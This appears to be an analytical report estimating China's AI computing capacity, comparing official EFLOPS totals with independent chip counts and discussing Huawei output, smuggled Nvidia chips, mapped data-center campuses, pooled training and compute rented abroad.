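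At a guessed price of about $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 H200s. These would need about 112 MW and provide about as much computing as Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's whole Horinger campus. Nvidia's accounts show the total but not the chips' locations, and some may be in Hong Kong. Assuming a four-month lag, chips sold between August and October would start running between December and February. An analyst assessing a ByteDance or Tencent building that opens this winter should therefore allow for some H200s, even if most new buildings hold Chinese chips.

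### Huawei's output and the memory shortage

Estimates of how many AI chips Huawei makes have varied widely. In June 2025, American officials expected it to make 200,000 that year. According to TrendForce, they later concluded that Huawei could make several million 910Cs in 2026. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis argued that 200,000 was far too low and put the 2025 total at 805,000 Ascend chips of all kinds. Epoch AI estimates 800,000, but its modeling uses SemiAnalysis data, so the two estimates may not be independent.

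The main limit on Huawei's output is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Patel and colleagues estimated that China had obtained 13 million stacks from foreign suppliers, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. They expected Chinese factories to make enough HBM in 2026 for only another 250,000 to 300,000, so Huawei's output would fall without smuggling.

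Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to nearly double in 2026, to 1.5 million chips. It estimates that half of these will be 950PRs, which use a slower kind of memory that China can make in quantity. Another 430,000 would be 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled memory, and 320,000 would be 950DTs. Together they would provide as much computing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100s. An analyst who knew only the number of chips and assumed they were all 910Cs would estimate the equivalent of 1.14 million H100s, about 30 percent too high.

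The shortage has also made chips more expensive. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) reports that Huawei now quotes more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT card, 20 to 50 percent more than two months earlier. Epoch AI had assumed a price of about $20,000. A billion dollars would buy about 50,000 chips at that price but only about 27,000 at the new one, so an analyst who estimates chip counts from a project's budget using the older price could overestimate them by almost a factor of two.

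The published figures are hard to reconcile either way. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026. If Huawei sold 320,000 950DTs at $37,000 each, those sales would leave almost none of that revenue for the other 1.2 million chips. Huawei may have agreed on lower prices earlier, and the chips it installs in its own data centers may not count as sales. It may also deliver far fewer 950DTs than Epoch AI expects. Outsiders don't have the unit sales figures to tell which explanation is right.

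*HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Huawei has asked some customers to find the memory themselves. Those customers may have to wait even after Huawei has a processor ready, so the four-month lag between sale and use would probably be too short for them.

### DeepSeek's order

A reported order from DeepSeek may help identify chips before a site opens. TechNode, citing Bloomberg, reports that the company plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data center it is building in Inner Mongolia. The data center is presumably the gigawatt project that Global Times places in Ulanqab. DeepSeek wants the chips for inference and does not currently plan to train models on them.

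At half an H100 each, the 160,000 chips in the reported order would provide about 80,000 H100e, roughly what Horinger has now. They would need about 280 MW if each used as much power as Epoch AI assumes for the 950DTs in Horinger's future Building 6. An analyst who knew only that the site would have 1 GW, and who assumed 910Cs, would estimate around 500,000 H100e. A full gigawatt of 950DTs would provide about 270,000 H100e, more than three times as much as the reported order.

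The order is still only a plan. Delivery could take more than a year, according to CBINEWS's *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026), a Chinese trade report that also relies on Bloomberg. The order equals half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and other customers want them too. If the building opens before the chips arrive, estimates based on its cooling equipment will far overstate the computing it contains.

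### Smuggled chips

Smuggled chips complicate site estimates because they could be almost anywhere. Two Biden administration officials believed that 25,000 banned Nvidia chips were in China. Those chips would need about 35 MW, less power than Epoch AI counts for Building 1 at Horinger. A company could also spread them over dozens of sites, a few racks at a time, without changing the outside of any building.

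A small share of smuggled chips can also shift an estimate noticeably if they are fast. If Blackwell chips used a tenth of the power on a 170 MW campus otherwise full of 910Cs, they would raise its total by about 13,000 H100e, or 16 percent. Huawei has little reason to use smuggled chips on its own campus, where it can install and show off its own. They are more plausible in rented space, where even the landlord may not know what is in a customer's servers.

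Finished models provide little evidence of where the chips that trained them are located. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on banned Blackwell chips, but it also quotes an export lawyer who says the training may have happened outside China.

### How Chinese chips change the estimate

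Beijing's effort to replace imported chips with Chinese ones makes it easier to estimate the capacity of a single state-backed site. If an analyst is confident that the supplier is Huawei, the plausible range for a 170 MW site shrinks from 32,000–213,000 H100e to about 47,000–95,000. The opening date can narrow it further, because Huawei sells only a few types of chip at a time. An order like DeepSeek's could identify the exact chip model.

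This advantage is smaller than it looks. Nvidia says it had 95 percent of the Chinese AI chip market in 2022, so an analyst who guessed "Nvidia" then would nearly always have been right about the maker. Foreign analysts now have to consider at least nine Chinese makers, and they know many of those makers' chips less well than Nvidia's.

The loss is greater for anyone adding up all the sites. Nvidia, a listed company, reports its revenue every quarter and publishes detailed specifications for its chips. When it sold $2.4 billion of chips to China, outsiders learned the amount within weeks. They have to infer Huawei's total from factory capacity, memory supplies and anonymous sources, and serious estimates for the same year have differed fourfold. An error in that total also affects the estimate for each site, because Epoch AI uses its sales estimates to judge which chips a site holds.

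Nvidia's accounts were never a complete record of where its chips ended up, because they listed sales by where it billed the customer. Chips smuggled into China would have appeared as ordinary sales to another country. Nvidia's Singapore subsidiary reported $104 billion in revenue in 2025, according to Technopolis News, and critics think that as much as a fifth of Nvidia's revenue came from demand linked to China.

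Huawei's output may also become easier to estimate. Epoch AI expects Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory to run out in 2026. After that, the number of Ascend chips with high-bandwidth memory will depend mainly on how much memory one Chinese company, CXMT, can produce, plus how much smugglers bring in. Foreign analysts can track the growth of a memory factory more easily than they can estimate a hidden stockpile, but they would still have to estimate how much of the memory works and how much goes to Huawei's competitors.

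## Checking site estimates against national totals

Chinese agencies regularly publish a national total for intelligent computing. Analysts can use it to see whether site estimates are plausible and how much capacity they have yet to locate. This works only if the total is roughly right, so a second estimate from outside the government is useful. ChinaTalk produced one in April 2026 by counting the AI chips that had reached China.

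### The official series

| Date | Official total | H100e if the total is 16-bit | H100e if the total is 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 EFLOPS | 0.80 million | 0.40 million |
| December 2025 | 1,590 EFLOPS | 1.61 million | 0.80 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 EFLOPS | 2.21 million | 1.10 million |
| 2030 (target) | 9,800 EFLOPS | 9.91 million | 4.95 million |

The totals come from two agencies. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced the June 2026 figure, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026), and the ministry's growth figure of 177 percent is consistent with the 788 EFLOPS reported for June 2025. The December figure comes from the National Data Administration, according to Global Times. The ministry seems to use a similar number, since People's Daily describes the 2030 target as an increase of more than fivefold on 2025,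 and going from 1,590 to 9,800 adds 5.2 times the starting figure.

The December figure looks a little high. Capacity at the end of 2025 would have been about 1,310 EFLOPS if it had grown by the same percentage in each half-year, or about 1,490 if it had grown by the same amount. Either growth slowed in 2026 or the National Data Administration counts slightly more capacity than the ministry does.

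News reports of the official totals usually leave out the precision. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) labels the June 2025 total of 2,185 EFLOPS as 16-bit, and some arithmetic supports this. At 32-bit precision, 1 EFLOPS takes about 15,000 H100s, so the total would take about 33 million. Epoch AI, cited by ChinaTalk, estimated that the leading designers had sold AI chips equivalent to 20 million H100s worldwide, so the official series can't be 32-bit. It could in principle be 8-bit, which would halve China's capacity, but the chip count makes that unlikely too.

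Epoch AI and ChinaTalk define H100e by 8-bit speed, while the official series apparently uses 16-bit speed. The figures are still comparable if the analyst divides the official total by the H100's 16-bit speed, 0.99 PFLOPS. The main AI chips in China, like the H100, are about twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, so each is worth about the same number of H100e at either precision. Dividing by the H100's 8-bit speed, 1.98 PFLOPS, would halve the estimate of China's capacity.

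It is less clear what officials include in their totals. A total could cover chips in the building but not switched on, gaming cards that companies use to run models, or the design capacity of a half-filled hall. The series has also grown much faster than outside forecasters expected. Tao reports that the research firm IDC predicted 1,037 EFLOPS for the end of 2025 and 2,782 for 2028. The official figure for 2025 was 53 percent above the forecast, and at the pace of early 2026 China would reach IDC's 2028 figure by the end of this year. Some of this growth may reflect better counting rather than more chips.

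### Counting the chips

ChinaTalk added up every kind of AI chip known to have reached China and converted each to H100e.

| Origin | H100e | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Total in China | about 1.8 million | |

ChinaTalk's headline figure is 2.8 million H100e because it also includes about 1 million H100e of remote compute (chips outside China that Chinese companies use over the network). The official total would exclude those chips, at least if officials count only data centers in China.

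The estimate of legal purchases is the most certain part because Nvidia and AMD are listed companies that report their revenue. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, but each one is so slow that together they equal only 224,000 H100e, roughly half of this category. The rest are mostly chips from before the October 2023 controls, such as the A100 and two versions that Nvidia altered for China, the A800 and H800. The range comes mainly from the A100, because Nvidia sold it worldwide and it is hard to tell how many went to China.

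By ChinaTalk's count, Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of the Chinese-made computing power, with about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs. The next largest supplier is Alibaba's chip unit, with 470,000 chips that come to only 70,500 H100e. All makers other than Huawei together total about 200,000 H100e. ChinaTalk considers these counts more reliable than those for smuggling, but notes that nobody has shown how closely Chinese chips match their specifications.

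The smuggling estimate is much weaker. For 2024, ChinaTalk used a median of 140,000 chips from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank whose estimates ranged from 17,500 to 780,000. For 2025, it ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value from a plausible range for each unknown, such as the number of chips per smuggling case, and adds up the results. After 200,000 draws, the median was 312,000 H100e, with a 90 percent range of 176,000 to 565,000.

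The national smuggling estimate depends heavily on the input ranges. Its median was 240,000 until news broke of a plot by executives at the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China, and that one case raised the estimate by 30 percent. The two Biden administration officials' figure of about 25,000 banned chips in China is far below the 140,000 estimated for 2024 alone, but just inside the think tank's range.

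The low ends of the three ranges add up to 1.15 million H100e, and the high ends add up to 3 million. The three estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent, the 90 percent range for the total is narrower, at roughly 1.4 to 2.7 million.

### Confirmation or coincidence

ChinaTalk's count mostly covers chips sold by the end of 2025, so it should be compared with the official total for December, 1.61 million H100e. ChinaTalk's count is 13 percent higher, but some of those chips would not have been running yet. If the lag was four months, as Cottier and Bye assumed for Huawei's campus, about 1.5 million H100e would have been running in December, slightly less than the official total. ChinaTalk also didn't subtract chips that had burned out.

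The two figures seem to be independent, so their agreement is real evidence. ChinaTalk built its estimate from sales and smuggling reports, and a reader asked in the comments whether the official 1,590 EFLOPS changed it. The agreement makes an 8-bit reading of the official series very unlikely, since that would put China at 0.8 million H100e in December, below even the sum of ChinaTalk's low-end estimates. It also makes it unlikely that Chinese officials are inflating the total severalfold.

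The close match is partly luck, though. Any official total between about 1,400 and 2,700 EFLOPS would have fallen within the chip count's range, so the comparison couldn't detect a 30 percent exaggeration. Errors could also cancel out, since companies with smuggled chips may not want to report them to a ministry. If the official total includes none of these chips, it should be compared with the 1.36 million H100e of legal and Chinese-made chips, and would be 18 percent too high.

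ChinaTalk published another estimate the next day, based on how much computing Chinese companies need to train and run their models. It also came to about 2.8 million H100e, but its author describes it as the less precise of the two and admits to a lot of guesswork. Because the estimate includes remote compute, it would be consistent with far fewer than 1.8 million H100e in China if companies rented more abroad.

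A harder test is whether enough chips were available to explain the growth. The official total rose by 595 EFLOPS in the first half of 2026, or about 600,000 H100e. If chips start running four months after they ship, those that started in that half shipped between September 2025 and February 2026.

| Supply from September 2025 to February 2026 | Assumption | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei, September to December | A third of the 2025 output that Patel and colleagues estimated | 182,000 |
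| Huawei, January and February | A sixth of Epoch AI's forecast for 2026 | 147,000 |
| Smuggled chips | Half of ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 | 156,000 |
| Other Chinese makers | Half of everything ChinaTalk counted for them | 100,000 |
| Total | | 585,000 |

Known supply is just enough to explain the rise. The assumption for the smaller Chinese makers is generous, and Huawei probably made fewer chips in early 2026 than its average for the year. Without smuggling, supply would cover only about 70 percent of the increase. There were no large legal imports to fill the gap, because the first H200s arrived in August.

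The growth in the second half of 2025 is harder to explain. The official total rose by about 810,000 H100e, but the same method gives a supply of only about 530,000. Officials may have started counting capacity they had previously missed, in which case part of the 177 percent growth came from better counting. Working backwards from ChinaTalk's count suggests that chips worth about 1 million H100e were already running in June 2025, when the official total was equivalent to 0.8 million. More smuggling could also explain some of the second-half gap, but even the high end of ChinaTalk's range for 2025 would close less than half of it.

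To get from 2,185 EFLOPS to the 2030 target of 9,800, China would have to add about 7.7 million H100e in four and a half years. That is 1.7 million a year, almost twice what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, importing 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. The target is less ambitious as a growth rate, about 40 percent a year, and Chinese memory production is expanding. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But most of the chips for the planned 9,800 EFLOPS have not been made yet.

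### How much of the total has a location

Epoch AI's current estimates for Huawei's campus at Horinger, Alibaba's at Zhangbei and VNET's in Ulanqab add up to 236,000 H100e, or 13 percent of ChinaTalk's count of 1.8 million. The share is lower when the dates match, because Horinger's capacity has quadrupled since the period that the chip count covers.

| Date | Horinger | Zhangbei | VNET Ulanqab | Sum | Share of official total |
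|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 19,000 | 16,000 | 123,000 | 158,000 | 10% |
| End of June 2026 | 41,000 | 32,000 | 123,000 | 196,000 | 9% |

Including Huawei's campus at Wuhu would raise this share. Cottier and Bye thought it likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. If Wuhu, like Horinger, has 81,000 H100e, the four campuses had about 317,000 by August 2026. That is about 13 percent of the national total, assuming the total kept growing at its early 2026 pace. Adding Runze's site in Pinghu would bring the share to about 15 percent, but this relies on a figure of 46 EFLOPS that CAICT reported, not on a measurement.

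One very large site could change this comparison. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* cites a Bloomberg report that the model developer Z.ai has finished building a gigawatt data center and switched part of it on. If the site were filled with 910Cs at Horinger's density, it would hold about 480,000 H100e, twice as much as the three measured campuses together. Bloomberg's source didn't name the chip supplier, and the size of the part now running matters more than the site's full gigawatt capacity.

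Researchers also know more than they publish. Epoch AI has a separate dataset of chip clusters, described in *GPU Clusters*, but it releases the Chinese entries only anonymously and rounds their values to one significant figure. This protects the details of individual clusters, but it also means readers cannot tell whether an entry is one of the campuses already on the map.

For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that its data center database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. When the database launched in 2025, its 13 American sites held about 15 percent of the world's capacity. The publicly known share of China's capacity is now roughly the same as the world's was then. This suggests that the Chinese share is low partly because people have done limited work to find the sites, and not only because of secrecy.

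More work of the same kind may not get China to 46 percent. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* includes sites with roughly 100 MW or more of planned IT power, with a lower threshold outside the United States. Smaller sites are harder to find, and China has many. A 20 MW site full of 910Cs would have about 10,000 H100e, so about 200 sites of that size could hold everything still missing from the map in mid-2026. Nearly 150 intelligent computing centers were operating in late 2024, according to a state newspaper that Irene and Nick cite, and almost 400 more were planned or under construction.

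Epoch AI's method also can't locate smuggled chips. It assigns each site the most likely mix of chips from known sales, and it assigns no banned chips to any of the three campuses. But smuggled chips account for a quarter of the computing in ChinaTalk's count, and even a complete list of buildings would not show where those chips are.

### A regional check on the site estimates

The share with a known location is much higher in Inner Mongolia. In May 2026 the region reported 297 EFLOPS, or about 300,000 H100e. Huawei's and VNET's campuses had an estimated 164,000 H100e between them, 55 percent of the total. The high share could mean that the region concentrates its AI computing on a few large campuses, as the planners intended, or that one of the site estimates is too high.

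VNET's estimate is the more doubtful of the two. Zhang put the whole of Ulanqab at 190 EFLOPS in late October, or about 192,000 H100e. VNET's 123,000 would be 64 percent of that, but its campus would account for only about a quarter of the electricity that the city's data centers use. Those shares are compatible if most of the other thirty-odd data centers run ordinary servers, as Apple's presumably does. But if VNET's tenant used H20s instead of 910Cs, the campus would have only about 42,000 H100e, or 22 percent of the city's total, which is close to its share of the electricity.

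That match is suggestive, but it doesn't show which chips are inside. The regional figures still give an analyst an upper limit on all the AI computing in a city, which satellite images can't provide. China publishes such figures because provinces and cities compete over them, and the planners' targets encourage that competition.

### Empty racks and inflated claims

The same competition gives people reasons to exaggerate. Tao reports that the central government has endorsed building somewhat ahead of demand and encouraged local governments to subsidize faster construction. More than 30 cities were developing AI computing centers by late 2025. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia reportedly offered to cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centers that use Chinese chips. Officials in poor regions may also promise capacity for which they have no customers, because a computing center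 can look like a way to attract companies that would otherwise never come.

Irene and Nick give an example from Science and Technology Daily, a state newspaper. A western city put its intelligent computing center in the countryside, over 20 kilometers away, because land there was cheap, the climate was cool and clean electricity was available. Less than half of the center's rack space was occupied, and its servers ran at less than 30 percent of their capacity. At most 15 percent of the center's planned computing capacity was therefore in use. The center cost more than 30 million yuan a year to run.

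Some of this waste was a side effect of the push for Chinese hardware. The Star's *Tech war* (2024) reported a glut of AI data centers and quoted experts who found chips from different Chinese brands hard to configure, especially in groups of more than 10,000. The northeastern city of Jixi had nevertheless signed a deal for a 14 billion yuan data center that would use only Chinese suppliers. A chip adds the same number of FLOPS to a national total whether or not it can be made to work with other chips.

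The official figures look much better. In June 2026 the "utilization rate of computing facilities" was 71.4 percent nationwide, according to People's Daily, which doesn't define the term. It could mean occupancy, the share of racks with equipment in them, or it could mean the share of time that the chips are busy. Occupancy seems more likely, because 71.4 percent is close to the 76 percent of racks reported for Horinger New Area and to the 74 percent of VNET's wholesale capacity that customers were using. Even with an average of 71.4 percent, many centers could be half empty. If the figure does measure occupancy, an analyst shouldn't use it to estimate how busy the chips are.

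The half-empty center is also an old example. Customers may have filled it since, given that Huawei's 910C has sold out and prices for newer Ascend chips have risen steeply. The glut of 2024 and the shortage of 2026 can also overlap, because halls can sit empty in places where nobody wants to rent while chips are short elsewhere. TechRadar's *China's Project Stargate rival is pushing new data centers across the country* describes a plan to connect remote sites and city data centers so that operators can sell idle capacity.

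Companies have their own reasons to overstate their computing business. ChinAI's *China's Compute Year in Review*, which translates an article from the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone, describes cloud providers splitting a project among themselves, where one may do 20 percent of the work but book all of the revenue to lift its share price. The manager of a leasing company told Leiphone that many listed firms never meant to build a computing business. Both practices inflate totals based on company announcements.

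Honestly reported figures can also mislead. China Daily reports that China Mobile's AI data centers have a "contracted scale" of more than 7 GW. At Horinger's ratio of 480 H100e per megawatt, 7 GW would support 3.4 million H100e, about one and a half times the official total for the whole country. Most of the 7 GW must be unbuilt, empty or used for something else.

This kind of exaggeration should affect lists of announced projects much more than the national total, because a city can announce any capacity but can only install chips that someone has made or smuggled. Some subsidies may even improve the evidence. Wuhu, for example, reportedly pays up to 30 percent of the cost of AI chips, which gives it good reason to ask for invoices.

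## Computing capacity that the hub map misses

The Chinese campuses that outsiders have located hold at most about 15 percent of the country's intelligent computing. Most of the rest is probably uncounted, meaning that its owners do not hide it but no outside analyst has yet mapped it. Capacity is concealed only if someone has tried to keep it secret. Smuggled chips are the clearest case, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e for them through 2025. More searching will turn up uncounted capacity, but finding concealed capacity may take an informant or a criminal investigation.

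### Small and older centers

Lichuan, a city in the mountains of Hubei province, is outside all eight hubs. It has few universities but has cool air and cheap hydropower, and Xinhua reports that it has an AI computing center serving tourism, local government and the aerospace industry. A satellite company built a ground station next to the center to process data as soon as it arrived. The center isn't secret, since state media have published photographs of its equipment, but an analyst who used only the hub list would miss it.

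Most Chinese data centers are small. Everlyn and colleagues tracked 24 GW across more than 1,000 facilities, an average of roughly 24 MW each, and the typical facility must be smaller because a few campuses have hundreds of megawatts. Epoch AI's directory mainly covers sites of about 100 MW or more, and Epoch acknowledges that the many smaller ones could add up to a significant amount of AI computing.

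Even centers that Chinese officials consider large can fall below the threshold. According to Global Times, the National Data Administration counted 42 "large" groups of AI chips that China had built or was building at the end of 2025. If "large" means at least 10,000 chips, as in the sector plan of August 2026, a group of Huawei 910Cs could need as little as 16 MW. Forty-two groups of that size would have the computing capacity of about 319,000 H100s, a fifth of the official total for the end of 2025.

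A complete list of data centers would still not show where the AI chips are. At Horinger's ratio of 480 H100e per megawatt, the official computing total for June 2026 would need about 4.6 GW of IT power, less than a fifth of the IT power that Everlyn and colleagues found. The rest of that capacity is used for ordinary servers or not used at all. The Chinese government monitors 1,129 computing facilities through a national platform, close to the number that Everlyn and colleagues track. If the two lists mostly overlap, outsiders already know about most of the buildings that Beijing monitors and mainly lack information about what is inside them.

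Company disclosures cover only part of this capacity. State telecom carriers own a third of national capacity, and ByteDance, the largest tenant, is privately held. GDS and VNET, the only two Chinese data center landlords listed in the United States, won barely a third of ByteDance's and Alibaba's orders between 2024 and September 2026.

Older data centers are another gap, because Epoch AI mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. ChinaTalk counted about 217,000 H100e of Nvidia A100, A800 and H800 chips that Chinese companies bought legally before Washington tightened its controls in October 2023, or 12 percent of all the computing it counted inside China. Some owners may have moved their chips since, but many chips are presumably still where they were first installed.

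### Tunnels and an undersea data center

Tencent built a data center in tunnels under a hill in Gui'an, in Guizhou. The site is easy to find because it is inside one of the ten clusters and Tencent has publicized it, but its size is harder to measure because the halls are underground. Chinese reports give its planned capacity as 300,000 servers. If an ordinary server draws 400 to 500 watts, the full site would draw 120 to 150 MW. Filled with 910Cs at Horinger's density, it would hold 58,000 to 72,000 H100e, or about 3 percent of the June 2026 total. The true figure is probably much lower, since Tencent designed the site for ordinary servers and opened it in 2018, well before the AI boom.

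The undersea data center off Shanghai's Lingang district matters even less to the total. Global Times describes it as the world's first connected directly to offshore wind power. Its reported planned capacity is 24 MW, about a twelfth of the 286 MW that Cottier and Bye estimated for the finished AI buildings at Horinger. With 910Cs it could provide about 11,500 H100e, half a percent of the national total. Even with Nvidia's Blackwell chips it would provide only about 30,000 H100e.

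Leaving out both sites would reduce an analyst's accuracy far less than misidentifying the chips at one large campus. The sites would matter more if China built many like them without announcing it, but there is no public evidence of that.

### Military and scientific computing

Concealment is most plausible for military computing, but there is little public evidence. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates security threats using public records, lists tenders in which Chinese state and defense-linked institutions sought very small numbers of restricted Nvidia chips. CAICT, the government institute whose data center statistics many analysts use, awarded a contract for four A100s, or about 1.3 H100e. The supplier belonged to a state-linked conglomerate and was not an authorized Nvidia distributor. Shanghai Maritime University wanted two A800s and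 ten gaming cards to operate a container terminal remotely.

These tenders show that state institutions still want restricted chips, but they don't show how much computing the armed forces have, because a military unit is unlikely to advertise a large classified purchase. Strider and SCSP describe military-civil fusion, the policy of sharing technology between the armed forces and civilian organizations, as part of China's AI buildout, so the military may also use civilian data centers. If it does, some of its computing is already in the national total. Officials haven't said whether the total also covers military sites.

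Scientific supercomputers are easier to assess. Chinese statistics put them in a separate category from intelligent computing, so the official AI total should exclude them. The omission is probably small, because these machines are built mainly for high-precision arithmetic. In 2021 a Chinese team simulated a quantum computer on a new Sunway supercomputer and reported 4.4 EFLOPS in a mix of low and high precision. About 4,500 H100s running at peak speed would match that. The operators did not enter the machine in that year's Top500 ranking of supercomputers, although the team's paper won a major international prize.

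### Pooled computing

China also plans to make many separate sites work as one system. By June 2026 it had more than 70 data links between hubs and other important regions, and the government had approved 17 regional interconnection points, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026). A national service platform, which has more than 10,000 business users and offers over 2,000 computing products, is connecting the platforms of 31 provincial-level regions.

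Such a network is immediately useful for running finished models. One group of chips can answer a user's question by itself, so the network has to carry only the question and the answer. A signal takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 2,000 km through optical fiber, a delay most chatbot users would not notice. Operators can therefore send requests to any site with idle chips and a copy of the model.

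Training is harder to spread out because the sites have to keep their copies of the model in agreement. In the standard method, each site works through part of the data, calculates how the model should change, and shares the result with the others before the next step. For a model with 500 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers it learns) at two bytes each, that means about 1 terabyte per exchange:

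1 terabyte × 8 bits per byte ÷ 100 gigabits per second = 80 seconds

If each step takes 16 seconds of calculation, the chips would be busy for only 16 of every 96 seconds, or 17 percent of the time. With a faster connection of 10 terabits per second, the exchange would take 0.8 seconds and the chips would be busy 95 percent of the time. The sites can also communicate less often. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers published DiLoCo, a method in which each group of chips trains alone for hundreds of steps before sharing its changes. With an exchange every 500 steps, the chips would be busy 99 percent of the time even on the slower connection.

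This arithmetic matters when judging official claims about efficiency. China's Future Network Test Facility is a research network that joins about 40 cities. In December 2025 state media reported that a pool of AI computing on this network was 98 percent as efficient as a single data center. They also described a test in which researchers moved 72 terabytes of telescope data in about 1.6 hours, a rate of 100 gigabits per second.

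The 98 percent figure could be true, but it means little without the size of the model, the number of chips and how often the sites exchanged updates. A small model on a few slow chips would easily reach 98 percent. If the sites rarely communicated, the chips could be busy nearly all the time while the model learned less from each step, and a measure based on busy time would not reflect that loss.

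Ordinary pooling is also limited so far. At the end of 2025, the platform that monitors the 1,129 facilities could schedule only 110 EFLOPS, about 7 percent of China's intelligent computing, according to Global Times. "Schedulable" may mean only that customers can rent the capacity through the platform, not that the facilities can all work on one training run. Many of them have different brands of chips, which engineers already struggle to combine within a single building.

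Chinese developers still have a strong reason to make pooled training work. Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger has roughly 7 percent of the AI computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The estimates for Horinger, Zhangbei and VNET's Ulanqab campus add up to about a fifth of Colossus 2's capacity. A Chinese company that wanted to train a model on that scale in China would need to use many campuses at once.

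Analysts should therefore stop treating the largest campus as the upper limit on a Chinese training run. They could instead add up the capacity of large campuses that have fast connections to each other, and use the national total as the outer limit. Pooling does less to weaken the assumption that the sites are visible. A run split between Horinger and Ulanqab, for example, would use two campuses that analysts have already photographed and measured, although satellite images would not show that the two were working together.

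### The odds of detecting an undeclared data center

Studies of how to verify AI agreements suggest that large sites are easier to find than small ones, but they do not support a precise probability of finding either. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that electricity use alone would not reveal a site with only 1,000 H100e. But a site of several hundred megawatts takes a year or more to build, needs a large grid connection and involves many suppliers. A government that combines satellite images with other intelligence would have a good chance of noticing it before it was finished.

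Satellite images can reveal a large building but may not show that it is used for AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that many of the ideal technical tools for verification don't exist yet, although physical inspections could often take their place. Inspectors need a known location and the host country's permission, so inspections are more useful for checking a declared site than for finding an undeclared one.

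Researchers' public success in finding Chinese campuses is weak evidence that a secret one would be found. Epoch AI usually starts from a company announcement, a news story or a database entry, and it acknowledges that some data centers will be too obscure to appear in any of these. Most of the sites it has found belong to owners who wanted publicity or at least tolerated it.

Comparing national totals can't reveal this missing capacity either. Horinger's 81,000 H100e is less than 4 percent of the official total for June 2026, while ChinaTalk's estimate of chips in China has a likely range more than a million H100e wide. China could have one or several other places with as much capacity as Horinger without creating a visible conflict between the official total and ChinaTalk's estimate.

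### Remote compute

The largest category is remote compute outside China, for which ChinaTalk's median estimate is 1,026,000 H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The median is higher than ChinaTalk's total for Chinese-made chips. ChinaTalk starts with known projects in Southeast Asia, of which ByteDance's project with Oracle in Johor, Malaysia, contributes the most uncertainty. It then adds ranges for data centers elsewhere, based on tenders and news reports, and multiplies the result to allow for undiscovered deals.

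That multiplier is partly guesswork, with little to check it against. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers how much of their computing served Chinese companies, and none would answer. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* sets only lower and upper limits, of 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The upper limit is so high because American cloud companies own about 80 percent of the world's advanced AI computing, and outsiders can't see most of their contracts.

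Recent figures suggest that ChinaTalk's median is reasonable and could be low. Everlyn and colleagues expect the data center capacity that large Chinese internet companies lease abroad to double between 2026 and 2029, to about 4 GW. That implies about 2 GW now, enough for 1.4 million H100s if the buildings were full. That figure excludes hundreds of thousands of chips that the companies rent from Western cloud providers. But some of the leased space may not have chips in it.

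The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated remote compute at 1 million H100e in 2026 and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). It expected China's total available computing to grow from 4.6 million to 8.8 million H100e over the same period, raising the remote share from 22 to 32 percent. Its figures imply 3.6 million H100e inside China in 2026, compared with 2.2 million in the official total for June, so its estimates may all be too high.

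In a May paper, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. The delay between China and the data centers doesn't seem to prevent large training runs, because the chips have to communicate quickly with each other but not with the engineers in Beijing. ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could train on remote chips because of this delay. A reader made a similar objection to ChinaTalk's argument and suggested that Chinese rules against sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle.

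An analyst who searched the hubs for those training runs would therefore have missed them, because they took place outside China. Renting chips abroad has mostly been legal, so this capacity is better described as uncounted than concealed. But the Carnegie Endowment thinks Chinese companies probably prefer to rent in third countries rather than the United States, because the US government can collect intelligence more easily on its own soil.

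American officials also lacked information about how Chinese AI companies rent advanced chips. In May 2026, BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, issued guidance telling exporters that they need a license to supply such chips to Chinese-headquartered companies, even outside China. The guidance covered chips the companies acquired but did not stop them from renting chips. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that a US agency was still mapping how Chinese AI companies rented them.

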